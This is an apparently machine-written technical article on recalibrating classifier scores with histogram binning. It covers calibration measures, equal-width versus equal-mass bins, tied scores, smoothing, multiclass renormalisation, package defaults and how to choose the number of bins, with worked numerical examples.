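# Recalibrating neural network predictions with bins: the effects of bin count and class imbalance

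## Calibration and how a trained network is recalibrated

A neural network classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and people tend to read that score as a probability. For example, they read a score of 0.8 for "spam" as an 80% chance that the email is spam. The network is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the emails with a score of 0.8 are spam, and the same holds at every other score.

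Many trained networks fail this test. Recalibration corrects a network's scores without changing the network. It compares the scores with the outcomes on labelled cases that the network did not train on, and fits a function, called the recalibrator, that turns each score into a corrected probability. One of the oldest recalibrators sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the frequency of the event in its bin. This method is easy to build, but its results depend on the number of bins and become unreliable when one class is rare.

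Weather forecasters used bins to check their probabilities long before neural networks existed. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reprints Hallenbeck's 1920 table, which groups 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, and it rained after eight of them, or 53%. A single forecast cannot be checked this way, because even when 80% forecasts are well calibrated, about one in five is followed by a dry day. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so measuring it requires deciding how to group them.

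### From logits to scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one unrestricted real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into scores that are positive and add up to 1:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the score is $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The logit is then the log-odds $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of about 1.39.

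Nothing in these formulas ties the scores to observed frequencies. Calibration is an extra condition. If $S$ is the score and $Y$ is 1 for a positive case and 0 otherwise, it requires

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Decisions based on predicted probabilities rely on calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate that if a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, acting only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8 minimizes the expected harm. With miscalibrated scores, the best cut-off could be different, and the user has to search for it again whenever the relative harm of the two errors changes.

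### Why recalibration needs fresh data

The calibration set consists of the labelled cases used only to fit the recalibrator. The recalibrator needs only the network's predictions, so the procedure works on any classifier (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). For a sense of scale, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and recalibration, and 10,000 for testing.

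A recalibrator has to be fitted to cases the network was not trained on, because a classifier performs better on its training cases than on new ones. According to *Probability calibration*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, a recalibrator fitted to the training cases pushes probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should. The problem is worse with large networks because they can classify nearly every training case correctly. Suppose that, among cases scored 0.9, a network is right on 99% of the training cases but only 75% of new ones. A recalibrator fitted to the training cases would raise the score to 0.99, when it should lower it to 0.75.

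Fresh data help only if they resemble the cases the network will later predict. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, calibration and test cases all come from the same distribution, and most of the theory of recalibration relies on the same assumption.

### Sharpness and the Brier score

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients have a disease. A model that outputs 0.3 for every patient is calibrated, because 30% of the patients with that score are ill, but the score doesn't help a doctor tell which ones.

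The constant forecast lacks sharpness: it does not separate cases with different outcome rates. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, define sharpness as the variance of the true outcome rate across the scores, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$. For the constant forecast this is zero. Calibration and sharpness both enter the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, which splits exactly into three terms:

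$$E[(Y-S)^2] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{outcome variance}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid S])}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{E\big[(S - E[Y \mid S])^2\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

The outcome variance depends only on the base rate, the share of cases that are positive, so no model can change it. In the disease example, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The constant forecast has neither sharpness nor miscalibration, so its Brier score is also 0.21.

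A second model for the same 100 patients outputs 0.6 for 50 of them, of whom 25 are ill, and 0.0 for the other 50, of whom 5 are ill. Both scores are off by 0.1, so the miscalibration term is 0.01. The two groups have true rates of 0.5 and 0.1, each 0.2 away from the base rate, so the sharpness is 0.04. The Brier score is 0.21 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.18, which is better than the calibrated model's score. A recalibrator that maps 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.0 to 0.1 would remove the miscalibration and lower the Brier score to 0.17.

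A lower Brier score therefore does not by itself mean better calibration, a warning also given in the scikit-learn guide. The comparison is clearer when both sets of predictions come from one network, before and after recalibration. A recalibrator uses only the network's scores, so it cannot separate cases that have the same score and cannot increase sharpness. Berta and colleagues argue that any improvement in the Brier score must then come from better calibration. A recalibrator preserves sharpness if it keeps different scores different, but binning can reduce sharpness because it merges scores.

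Brier's original definition sums the squared differences over all classes and ranges from 0 to 2, but many people now report half that sum. For two classes, the halved version is the formula above. Published Brier scores for the same predictions can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on the convention.

The main alternative is log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, which most classifiers minimise in training. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over all cases, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. A case contributes 0.22 if $p$ is 0.8 and 4.6 if $p$ is 0.01. If $p$ is exactly 0, the contribution is infinite, and Silva Filho and colleagues note that a single such case makes the whole average infinite. The second model above has five such cases, because five of the patients with a score of 0.0 are ill. After recalibration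 its log loss is about 0.51, against 0.61 for the constant forecast.

Mathematically, softmax never yields an exact 0 or 1, although rounding in a computer can produce one. Binning can easily produce either. For example, if a bin contains no positive calibration cases, its observed frequency is 0. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score for their comparisons because log loss can become infinite.

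### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows where a model is miscalibrated. The analyst sorts the test predictions into bins and plots one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high. Some older diagrams place each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the average score, which can make a perfectly calibrated model look wrong by up to half a bin's width. The diagram also does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so careful authors add a histogram. The analyst has to tune the number of bins by hand, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) remarks in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

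The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If $n$ predictions fall into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the usual estimate is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{freq}(B_m) - \mathrm{score}(B_m)\,\big|$$

where $\mathrm{score}(B_m)$ is the average score in the bin and $\mathrm{freq}(B_m)$ the observed frequency. With more than two classes, most papers keep only the highest score for each case, and the observed frequency becomes the share of cases in which the network's top class was right.

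Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions for pictures of cats, dogs and toads. With five bins of equal width, the highest scores fill only the top three:

| Bin | Predictions | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
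| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of about 0.104. Most of it comes from the last bin, where one of three answers is wrong. Nine predictions are far too few for a serious estimate, but even in large test sets, nearly empty bins are just as sensitive to a single answer. The binned estimate also has a bias that depends on the number of bins.

Over all nine predictions in the table, the mean score is 0.716 and the accuracy is 0.667, a difference of only 0.049. The ECE is twice as large because the scores are too low in the middle bin and too high in the other two. These errors partly cancel in the overall means, but the ECE adds up their sizes. The ECE equals the gap between mean score and accuracy only if the scores are off in the same direction in every bin. Otherwise it is larger.

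Like calibration itself, ECE does not account for sharpness. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that always outputs "cat" with a score of 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

### Top-label and class-wise calibration

Calibration has one meaning when there are two classes, but several when there are three or more. Top-label calibration applies only to the highest score, so among cases whose top score is 0.8, the top class should be right 80% of the time. Class-wise calibration applies to each class separately, so among cases with a score of 0.1 for "toad", 10% should be toads, whether or not "toad" was the top class. The strictest version applies to the whole vector of scores, so among cases with the same vector, the frequency of every class should match its score. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) shows by example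 that a classifier can satisfy both weaker conditions and still fail the strictest one.

The motivating example is a car's camera. One classifier outputs 0.9 for "no creature", 0.1 for "person" and 0 for "animal", while another outputs 0.9 for "no creature", 0 for "person" and 0.1 for "animal". The two outputs are identical under a top-label measure, though a car might well need to act differently on them.

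Class-wise calibration does not guarantee top-label calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a case with 40 instances. Twenty of them have a score of 0.4 for class 1, and 8 of those 20 belong to class 1, which matches the score. Top-label calibration groups instances by their highest score, so ten of the 20 drop out because another class scores higher, and ten other instances whose top score is 0.4 take their place. The top class is correct for only 7 of the 20 instances in this new group, or 35% instead of the predicted 40%.

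The choice matters a good deal for rare classes, because a class that seldom has the highest score contributes almost nothing to a top-label ECE, however wrong its scores are.

### Overconfidence in deep networks

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the neural networks of the time were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, a small five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100. LeNet's mean top score closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was much more accurate, at 72.2% against 55.1%, but it was overconfident, with a mean top score substantially higher than its accuracy.

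The paper graphs each network's mean top score but doesn't give the number. The gap between that mean and the network's accuracy can be no larger than its ECE, which with 15 bins is 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet. If the ResNet's scores were too high in every bin, the gap equals the ECE, and its mean top score was about 88.7%.

Across Guo and colleagues' image and text datasets, the ECE before recalibration was typically between 4 and 10%. It was higher in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks with batch normalisation, a technique that steadies training, also tended to be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, though they do not claim that these factors cause the miscalibration. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can still lower the log loss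 on them by making the scores more extreme. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the test images rose.

The finding is now partly out of date. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image models on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, and found that the models' scores were too low. One of these models, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate model was again worse calibrated, but its scores were too low instead of too high, so a recalibrator that can only lower the top scores would not help it.

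The same study also shows why the assumption of similar data matters. When Hekler and colleagues recalibrated EVA, another of the newer models, on ordinary images and then tested it on heavily corrupted ones, its ECE was 0.034 higher than without recalibration.

### Two families of recalibrator

Parametric recalibrators apply a formula with a few adjustable numbers to the logits. Platt scaling, for two classes, replaces the logit $z$ with $az + b$ and fits $a$ and $b$ on the calibration set. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single fitted number. Non-parametric recalibrators, which assume no such formula, include histogram binning and isotonic regression. Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function whose steps the data determine. Hybrid methods fit a parametric curve first and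 then bin its output.

A formula with one or two parameters needs little data, but it can correct only the distortions it can express. Silva Filho and colleagues observe that a logistic curve fitted to the scores themselves will miscalibrate a classifier that was already calibrated, because no choice of parameters leaves the scores unchanged. The same curve fitted to the logits can leave the scores unchanged, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

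Binning can correct a distortion of almost any shape if the bins are narrow enough, but it estimates each corrected probability only from the calibration cases in that bin. Dividing 5,000 calibration cases equally among 15 bins leaves about 333 cases for each estimate, while dividing them among 500 bins leaves ten.

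## Histogram binning step by step

Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, tested histogram binning on a charity's mailing records to estimate how likely each past donor was to give again. A letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a gift multiplied by its expected amount exceeded $0.68. For an expected gift of $15, the cut-off was about 4.5%.

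One of the classifiers was naive Bayes, which treats the facts about a person as independent of each other within each class. In practice these facts overlap, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence more than once and its scores are too close to 0 or 1. It still tends to rank people well, which is enough for histogram binning to group similar people together.

### The algorithm

The original version uses equal-mass bins and has four steps:

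1. Sort the calibration cases by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups of equal size, and record the scores at the cuts as the bin edges.
3. In each bin, average the labels, which are 1 for positive cases and 0 for the rest.
4. For a new case, find the bin that contains its score and output that bin's average.

Suppose the calibration set has 12 emails and the analyst wants three bins of four emails each. The four lowest scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and one of these emails is spam, so the first bin's value is 0.25. Two of the next four emails are spam, so the second bin's value is 0.50. The last four have scores between 0.80 and 0.99, and three are spam, so the third bin's value is 0.75. A new email with a score of 0.92 falls in the third bin and gets a corrected probability of 0.75.

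In general, if bin $B_b$ holds $n_b$ calibration cases with labels $y_i$, its value is

$$\hat{p}_b = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in B_b} y_i$$

The full procedure fits in a few lines:

```
fit(scores s, labels y, number of bins B):
    sort the n pairs (s[i], y[i]) by score
    edge[0] = 0;  edge[B] = 1
    for b = 1 to B-1:
        edge[b] = s[floor(n*b/B)]      # equal-mass

# equal-width: edge[b] = b/B
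    for b = 1 to B:
        value[b] = mean of y[i] over all i
                   with edge[b-1] < s[i] <= edge[b]
                   # bin 1 also includes a score of exactly 0

predict(new score t):
    find the bin b with edge[b-1] < t <= edge[b]
    return value[b]
```

The equal-mass edges above follow Sun and colleagues' definition. Some programs instead put a score that equals an edge into the bin above it, but this difference matters only when many scores are identical.

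Zadrozny and Elkan used ten bins and 95,412 records, or about 9,541 per bin. They advise fitting the bins on separate data for most classifiers, but considered this unnecessary for naive Bayes and fitted the classifier and the bins on the same records. On 96,367 test records, choosing recipients by the raw scores earned $9,531, less than the $10,560 from writing to everyone. Choosing them by the binned probabilities earned $14,642. Binning had not improved the ranking, so the gain came from better probabilities. The Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.1011 to 0.0953, compared with 0.0960 for a constant forecast at the base rate. That constant forecast earned $12,252, so a difference of 0.0007 in Brier score went with a difference of more than $2,000 in profit.

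The algorithm uses each calibration case twice, to place the bin edges and to compute the averages. An alternative is to split the calibration set and use one part for each step. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, compared the two approaches using credit card records and a model that predicts defaults. With 1,000 calibration cases and ten bins, the corrected probability was within 0.05 of the observed frequency for about 79% of test cases without splitting and about 63% with it. They also proved error bounds for the method without splitting. Their version leaves the cases that form the edges out of the averages, which changes the average in a bin of 100 cases by at most 0.01.

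### Equal-width and equal-mass edges

The choice of edges matters most when the scores are crowded together, as they often are in deep networks. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 calibration images into 100 classes, and the analyst recalibrates only the highest score for each image. The label is 1 if the top class was right and 0 if it was wrong. The table shows ten equal-width bins and ten equal-mass bins. The equal-mass edges are calculated as if the scores were spread evenly within each equal-width bin.

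| Bin | Equal-width range | Cases | Equal-mass range | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 to 0.1 | 5 | 0.000 to 0.657 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 0.657 to 0.841 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 10 | 0.841 to 0.907 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 15 | 0.907 to 0.920 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.920 to 0.933 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 25 | 0.933 to 0.947 | 100 |
| 7 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 35 | 0.947 to 0.960 | 100 |
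| 8 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.960 to 0.973 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 85 | 0.973 to 0.987 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 750 | 0.987 to 1.000 | 100 |

With equal-width bins, 750 of the 1,000 images get the same corrected probability. A user who wants to accept only predictions that are at least 98% certain can't identify them, even though the raw scores might have separated them well. Seven of the equal-mass bins lie entirely above 0.9, so they can separate a group with a 9% error rate from one with a 1% error rate.

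At the other end, two of the equal-width bins hold five cases each, so their values can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) gives such thinly filled bins as the reason to prefer equal-mass bins, which it calls uniform-mass. But equal-mass bins have to be very wide where scores are rare. If the network in the example was already calibrated, the first equal-mass bin would have a value of about 0.44, so binning would nearly triple the probability for an image with a score of 0.15.

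For a calibrated network with the scores in the table, equal-width bins do slightly better overall, with a total loss of about 0.0025 against 0.0039 for equal-mass bins. Merging scores reduces sharpness by about 0.0008 with equal-width bins and by about 0.0031 with equal-mass bins, nearly all of it in the first bin. Chance errors in the bin values add about 0.0017 to the expected Brier score with equal-width bins and about 0.0008 with equal-mass bins. Apart from chance errors, equal-width bins move a calibrated network's scores by less than 0.1, while the first equal-mass bin moves some scores much further. The order could reverse with other scores, or for a user who cares mainly about differences among scores above 0.9.

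Equal-width edges also have a practical advantage because the analyst can fix them before seeing any data. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) computes each bin value from two counts, the positive and negative cases in the bin. Several hospitals could add up such counts without sharing any patient's score. Equal-mass edges depend on the pooled scores, so the hospitals would first have to agree on the quantiles.

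### Tied scores and empty bins

The equal-mass recipe relies on all scores being different. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 top scores round to exactly 1. The 800th and 900th scores in the sorted list are then both 1, the same as the upper end of the scale, so the pseudocode would put all 300 cases into the eighth bin and leave the last two empty.

Software packages deal with this in different ways. In *Calibration of Binary and Multiclass Probabilities*, the manual for the R package probcal, Marinho (2026) describes dropping duplicate edges, so a user who asks for ten bins would get eight here. PyHealth, a Python library for medical data, adds random noise of up to $10^{-10}$ to every score, following the randomisation that Gupta and Ramdas use to extend their proof to tied scores. The noise randomly splits the 300 identical cases into three bins of 100. If the true rate is 0.97, the three observed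 frequencies will typically differ by a percentage point or two by chance. PyHealth also adds fresh noise to each new score, so the same image can get a different probability on the next run. Dropping the duplicates seems the better choice for a deployed system.

An equal-width bin is empty if no calibration score falls in it. The formula then divides zero by zero, but the program still needs a value because a later case might land in that bin. The choice of value matters in practice, though it may not in theoretical work, where *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) allows any number between 0 and 1. Marinho's package copies the value of the nearest non-empty bin, while the PyHealth code uses 0.5, which would be a bad guess for a class with a base rate of 1%. Equal-mass bins are rarely empty once noise has broken the ties.

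### Smoothing small counts

Smoothing adds imaginary cases to a bin, so that its value is never exactly 0 or 1 and the log loss stays finite. If $k$ of its $n$ cases are positive, the Laplace correction replaces $k/n$ with $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which moves the value towards 1/2. Zadrozny and Elkan argue that this makes little sense when the classes are very unequal, and move the value towards the base rate $\pi$ instead:

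$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + \pi m}{n + m}$$

They suggest choosing $m$ so that $\pi m$ is about 10. They applied the formula to the end groups of a decision tree, which classifies people by a series of questions, but it works for any group of cases. With a base rate of 5% and $m = 200$, the formula narrowed the range of the tree's probabilities from 0–1 to 0.022–0.102.

However, the base rate is a poor target for bins whose scores are far from it. If the network in the 1,000-image example is right 88% of the time, the rule gives an $m$ of about 11.4. For a bin of scores between 0.1 and 0.2, with one correct answer among five cases, the estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.67, whereas the Laplace correction would give 0.29. The low scores already indicate that these images are difficult, and smoothing towards the overall accuracy discards that information.

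### Changed rankings and decisions

Binning gives all the scores in a bin the same probability, which removes their order. In the charity test, the binned probabilities were enough to pick out the best tenth of the list but not the best twentieth. The raw scores were enough for both. Someone who needs a finer ranking can rank by the raw scores and use the corrected probabilities only for decisions that depend on how large the probability is.

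Binning can also reverse the order of cases. The algorithm averages each bin separately, so a bin with higher scores can get a lower value. Suppose the network is right on 4 of the 10 images with scores between 0.2 and 0.3 in the table's equal-width bins, and on 5 of the 15 with scores between 0.3 and 0.4. The bin values are 0.40 and 0.33, so an image with a score of 0.28 now ranks above one with a score of 0.32. A user who accepts images with bin values above 0.35 would accept the image with the lower score and reject the other.

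Reversals can also occur in bins that hold many cases. The seventh and eighth equal-mass bins in the table hold 100 cases each, but their edges are so close that the true rates for a calibrated network would be about 0.953 and 0.967. The observed frequencies would be in the wrong order by chance about a quarter of the time.

*FairCal* (2021), a paper on checking whether two photographs show the same person, explains why reversals can be a problem. If the corrected probabilities always rise with the scores, a cut-off on the probabilities has an equivalent cut-off on the scores, and the accuracy is the same either way. Reversals break that equivalence. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) points out that in object detection they can also change average precision, a common measure of how well a detector ranks its detections. Isotonic regression prevents reversals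 by pooling adjacent bins whose values are out of order.

Even without reversals, any cut-off accepts or rejects all the images in a bin together. If the top equal-width bin in the example has a value of 0.95, a cut-off of 0.94 accepts all 750 of its images and a cut-off of 0.96 rejects them all.

### More than two classes

The usual extension to $K$ classes is one-vs-rest. For each class, the analyst labels the calibration cases 1 if they belong to the class and 0 if they don't, and fits a separate histogram to the scores for that class. A new case then gets $K$ corrected values $r_1, \dots, r_K$. These come from separate fits and rarely add up to 1, so the program divides each by their sum:

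$$q_k = \frac{r_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j}$$

Suppose a picture has scores of 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0.1 for "toad", and the three histograms return 0.45, 0.55 and 0.25. These add up to 1.25, and dividing by that sum gives final probabilities of 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20. The predicted class has changed from cat to dog, and changes like this are how one-vs-rest binning can lower a network's accuracy. The division also undoes part of the recalibration, since 55% of the calibration pictures in the same "dog" bin were dogs but the final probability is 0.44. Marinho warns against reading the final numbers as the outputs of the separate recalibrators, and adds that one-vs-rest does not guarantee calibration of the whole set of probabilities.

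The division fails if all $K$ values are zero, in which case Marinho's package gives every class a probability of $1/K$. PyHealth adds tiny random numbers to both the scores and the bin values, so its code would instead divide this random noise by its sum and return arbitrary probabilities.

With many classes, one-vs-rest can make calibration worse. TorchUncertainty's *Histogram Binning, Isotonic Regression, and BBQ tutorial* recalibrates a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, using ten bins, 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing. The ECE rises from 9.67% to 10.54%. The tutorial attributes this to a shortage of data, calculating an average of five points per bin for each class. That average matches the number of positive cases, since each class has 5,000 scores but only about 50 of the images belong to it.

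Renormalisation may have contributed. The 100 scores for an image add up to 1, so at most nine of them can exceed 0.1. If the bins have equal widths, the other 91 or more fall in the lowest one. Suppose the top class has a recalibrated value of 0.90 and each of the other 99 classes gets the lowest bin's value of 0.002. Those 99 values add 0.198, which brings the total to 1.098, and dividing by that total lowers the top class's value to 0.82.

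### Software defaults

"Histogram binning" can mean different things in different packages. The Python calibration library netcal defaults to ten equal-width bins and uses one-vs-rest for more than two classes. Users who want the equal-mass version of 2001 have to set `equal_intervals=False`. Marinho's package also defaults to ten equal-width bins. TorchUncertainty stores one set of edges for all classes, and its reference page for *IsotonicRegressionScaler* describes the histogram method's bins as pre-defined. The tutorial uses ten bins and describes 10 to 20 as typical.

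PyHealth uses 15 equal-mass bins by default. Its `calibrate` function accepts a different number but uses it only for two-class problems, so problems with more classes always get 15 bins. In the documentation of pycalib's *HistogramBinning*, the function signature sets the default to 20 equal-mass bins, but the parameter description says the default is equal-width. Anyone reporting a result from histogram binning should therefore state the bin type and the number of bins as well as the package.

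## How the number of bins changes the recalibrated probabilities

The packages above default to 10, 15 or 20 bins, and the choice affects the corrected probabilities. A few wide bins merge cases with different outcome rates, which reduces sharpness. Many narrow bins keep those cases apart, but each bin holds few labels, so its observed frequency can be far from the true rate by chance. This is a bias-variance trade-off, in which merging cases causes bias and having few labels per bin causes variance.

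The standard error gives the typical size of the chance error. For a bin with $m$ labels and a true rate of $p$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

At a rate of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 labels and 0.09 with 20, so a bin with 20 labels could easily get a value of 0.7 or 0.9. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

Suppose a calibrated network has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the analyst sorts 1,000 calibration cases into equal-mass bins. The table shows how much each of the two losses adds to the expected Brier score.

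| Bins | Cases per bin | Chance error | Lost sharpness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0208 | 0.0212 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0009 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0083 | under 0.0001 | 0.0084 |

Ten bins do best here. This network was already calibrated, so each total is the amount by which binning worsens the Brier score. With the same spread of true rates, ten bins would improve a miscalibrated network's Brier score only if its original miscalibration term was above 0.0025, meaning that its scores were typically off by more than 0.05.

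Merging cases also weakens the ranking. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, proved that, with plenty of calibration data, equal-mass binning with $B$ bins lowers the AUC by at most $1/(2B)$, which is 0.05 for ten bins and 0.01 for 50. The loss can be much smaller. On the charity's mailing records, binning the scores of a logistic regression lowered the AUC only from 0.613 to 0.610.

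### A bound on the error in every bin

The standard error describes a typical bin, but someone who relies on all the bin values may want a limit on the worst one. Gupta and Ramdas proved such a limit for equal-mass bins. With $n$ calibration cases and $B$ bins, there is a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ that every bin value is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

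of the true rate in its bin, where $\lfloor n/B \rfloor$ is $n/B$ rounded down. For 1,000 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.11 with 5 bins, 0.16 with 10 and 0.21 with 15. The result holds for any network and any distribution of cases, as long as the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from that distribution.

The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that the average of $m$ independent labels differs from its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more. The bound is $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Gupta and Ramdas set it equal to $\alpha/B$ for each bin, so the chance that any of the $B$ bins has an error that large is at most $\alpha$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula. Here $m$ is $\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1$ because their version leaves the cases that form the bin edges out of the averages.

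Hoeffding's inequality requires independent labels, and equal-mass bins could violate this requirement because the calibration scores also determine the bin edges. The proof shows that leaving out the cases at the edges is enough to keep the labels independent. Suppose there are 101 cases and the edge between two bins is the median score, which is the 51st. Given that score, the 50 cases below it behave like 50 independent new draws from all possible cases with lower scores, regardless of the cases above it. The same is true of the cases between any two edges.

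The bound is loose because it must hold for every possible true rate. In a bin with about 100 labels, the standard error is largest at a rate of 0.5, where it is 0.05. Even at that rate, a normal approximation with a 1% failure chance per bin would give a limit of 0.13 instead of 0.16. At a rate of 0.01, a limit of 0.16 is almost uninformative. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues published a similar bound in 2014, but theirs is twice as large, and their proof doesn't address the double use of the scores.

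The limit is smaller if the user accepts a weaker guarantee. If it only needs to hold for a randomly chosen new case with 90% probability, $\ln(2B/\alpha)$ becomes $\ln(2/\alpha)$, and the limit for ten bins falls from 0.16 to 0.12. The true ECE, averaged over possible calibration sets, is at most $\sqrt{B/(2n)}$, or about 0.07. Both results require that no two bins have the same value, which a tiny random change to the values can ensure.

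### What splitting the calibration set costs

Before this proof, Gupta and Ramdas knew of an equally general guarantee only for binning with a split calibration set, where some cases are used to place the bin edges and the rest to compute the bin values. With an even split, only half the labels contribute to the bin values, which makes the standard errors about 40% larger.

In theory, the disadvantage of splitting looks far greater. Suppose an analyst uses ten bins and wants the error for a new case to be at most 0.1 with 90% probability. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that the guarantee requires about 17,500 calibration cases for the split version, compared with 1,500 for the version without splitting. The gap is large because the older proof, which covers the split version, has several steps that each loosen the bound. The requirement would be even higher than 17,500 without the assumption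 that a constant of 2,000 in one step could be reduced to 100.

In their credit card test, both the split and unsplit versions needed far less calibration data than the proofs require. They used 10,000 records to train a logistic regression and another 5,000 for Platt scaling, and drew 100 random pairs of calibration and test sets from a further 15,000. Without splitting, 500 calibration cases were enough to bring 90% of test cases within 0.1 of the observed frequency. Splitting roughly doubled the data needed, to 1,000 cases.

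Gupta and Ramdas also tried equal-width bins and isotonic regression on the same records. Both were accurate for most test cases but did poorly when judged by their worst bin, because they tend to produce some bins with very few cases.

### The cube-root rule

The bound alone cannot determine the number of bins, $B$, because it is always smallest with a single bin. With one bin, 150 calibration cases are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 90% probability, but every case then gets the same forecast, so the forecasts have no sharpness. A rule for choosing $B$ must also account for the sharpness lost when bins are merged.

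Sun and colleagues add the two losses together and look for the smallest total. The calibration loss comes from chance errors in the bin values. Each bin has about $n/B$ labels, so the expected squared error of its value is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n/B} \le \frac{B}{4n}$$

and the loss is of order $B/n$.

The sharpness loss depends on how quickly the true rate changes as the score rises. Suppose that between any two scores, the true rate changes by at most $K$ times the share of cases that lie between them. An equal-mass bin holds about $1/B$ of the cases, so the true rates within it differ by at most about $K/B$. Replacing them all with their average costs at most about $K^2/B^2$. The total therefore has the form

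$$R(B) \approx \frac{aB}{n} + \frac{c}{B^2}$$

where $a$ and $c$ do not depend on $B$ or $n$. Its derivative, $a/n - 2c/B^3$, is zero at

$$B^* = \left(\frac{2c}{a}\right)^{1/3} n^{1/3}$$

The best number of bins thus grows with the cube root of the calibration set's size. With eight times as much data, the best number of bins only doubles, so each bin gets four times as many labels. At $B^*$ both losses shrink in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues had already suggested a bin count of about $n^{1/3}$, based on older theory about histogram classifiers. Sun and colleagues derived the rule for recalibration itself, although they ignored some logarithmic factors when they minimised the total.

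For the evenly spread scores in the table above, $a$ is 1/6 and $c$ is 1/12, so the formula gives $n^{1/3}$ bins, or ten bins for 1,000 cases.

The rule rests on three assumptions besides independent calibration cases:

- The scores have a continuous distribution, so ties don't occur.
- The true rate never falls as the score rises.
- The true rate changes by at most $K$ times the share of cases between two scores, as in the derivation.

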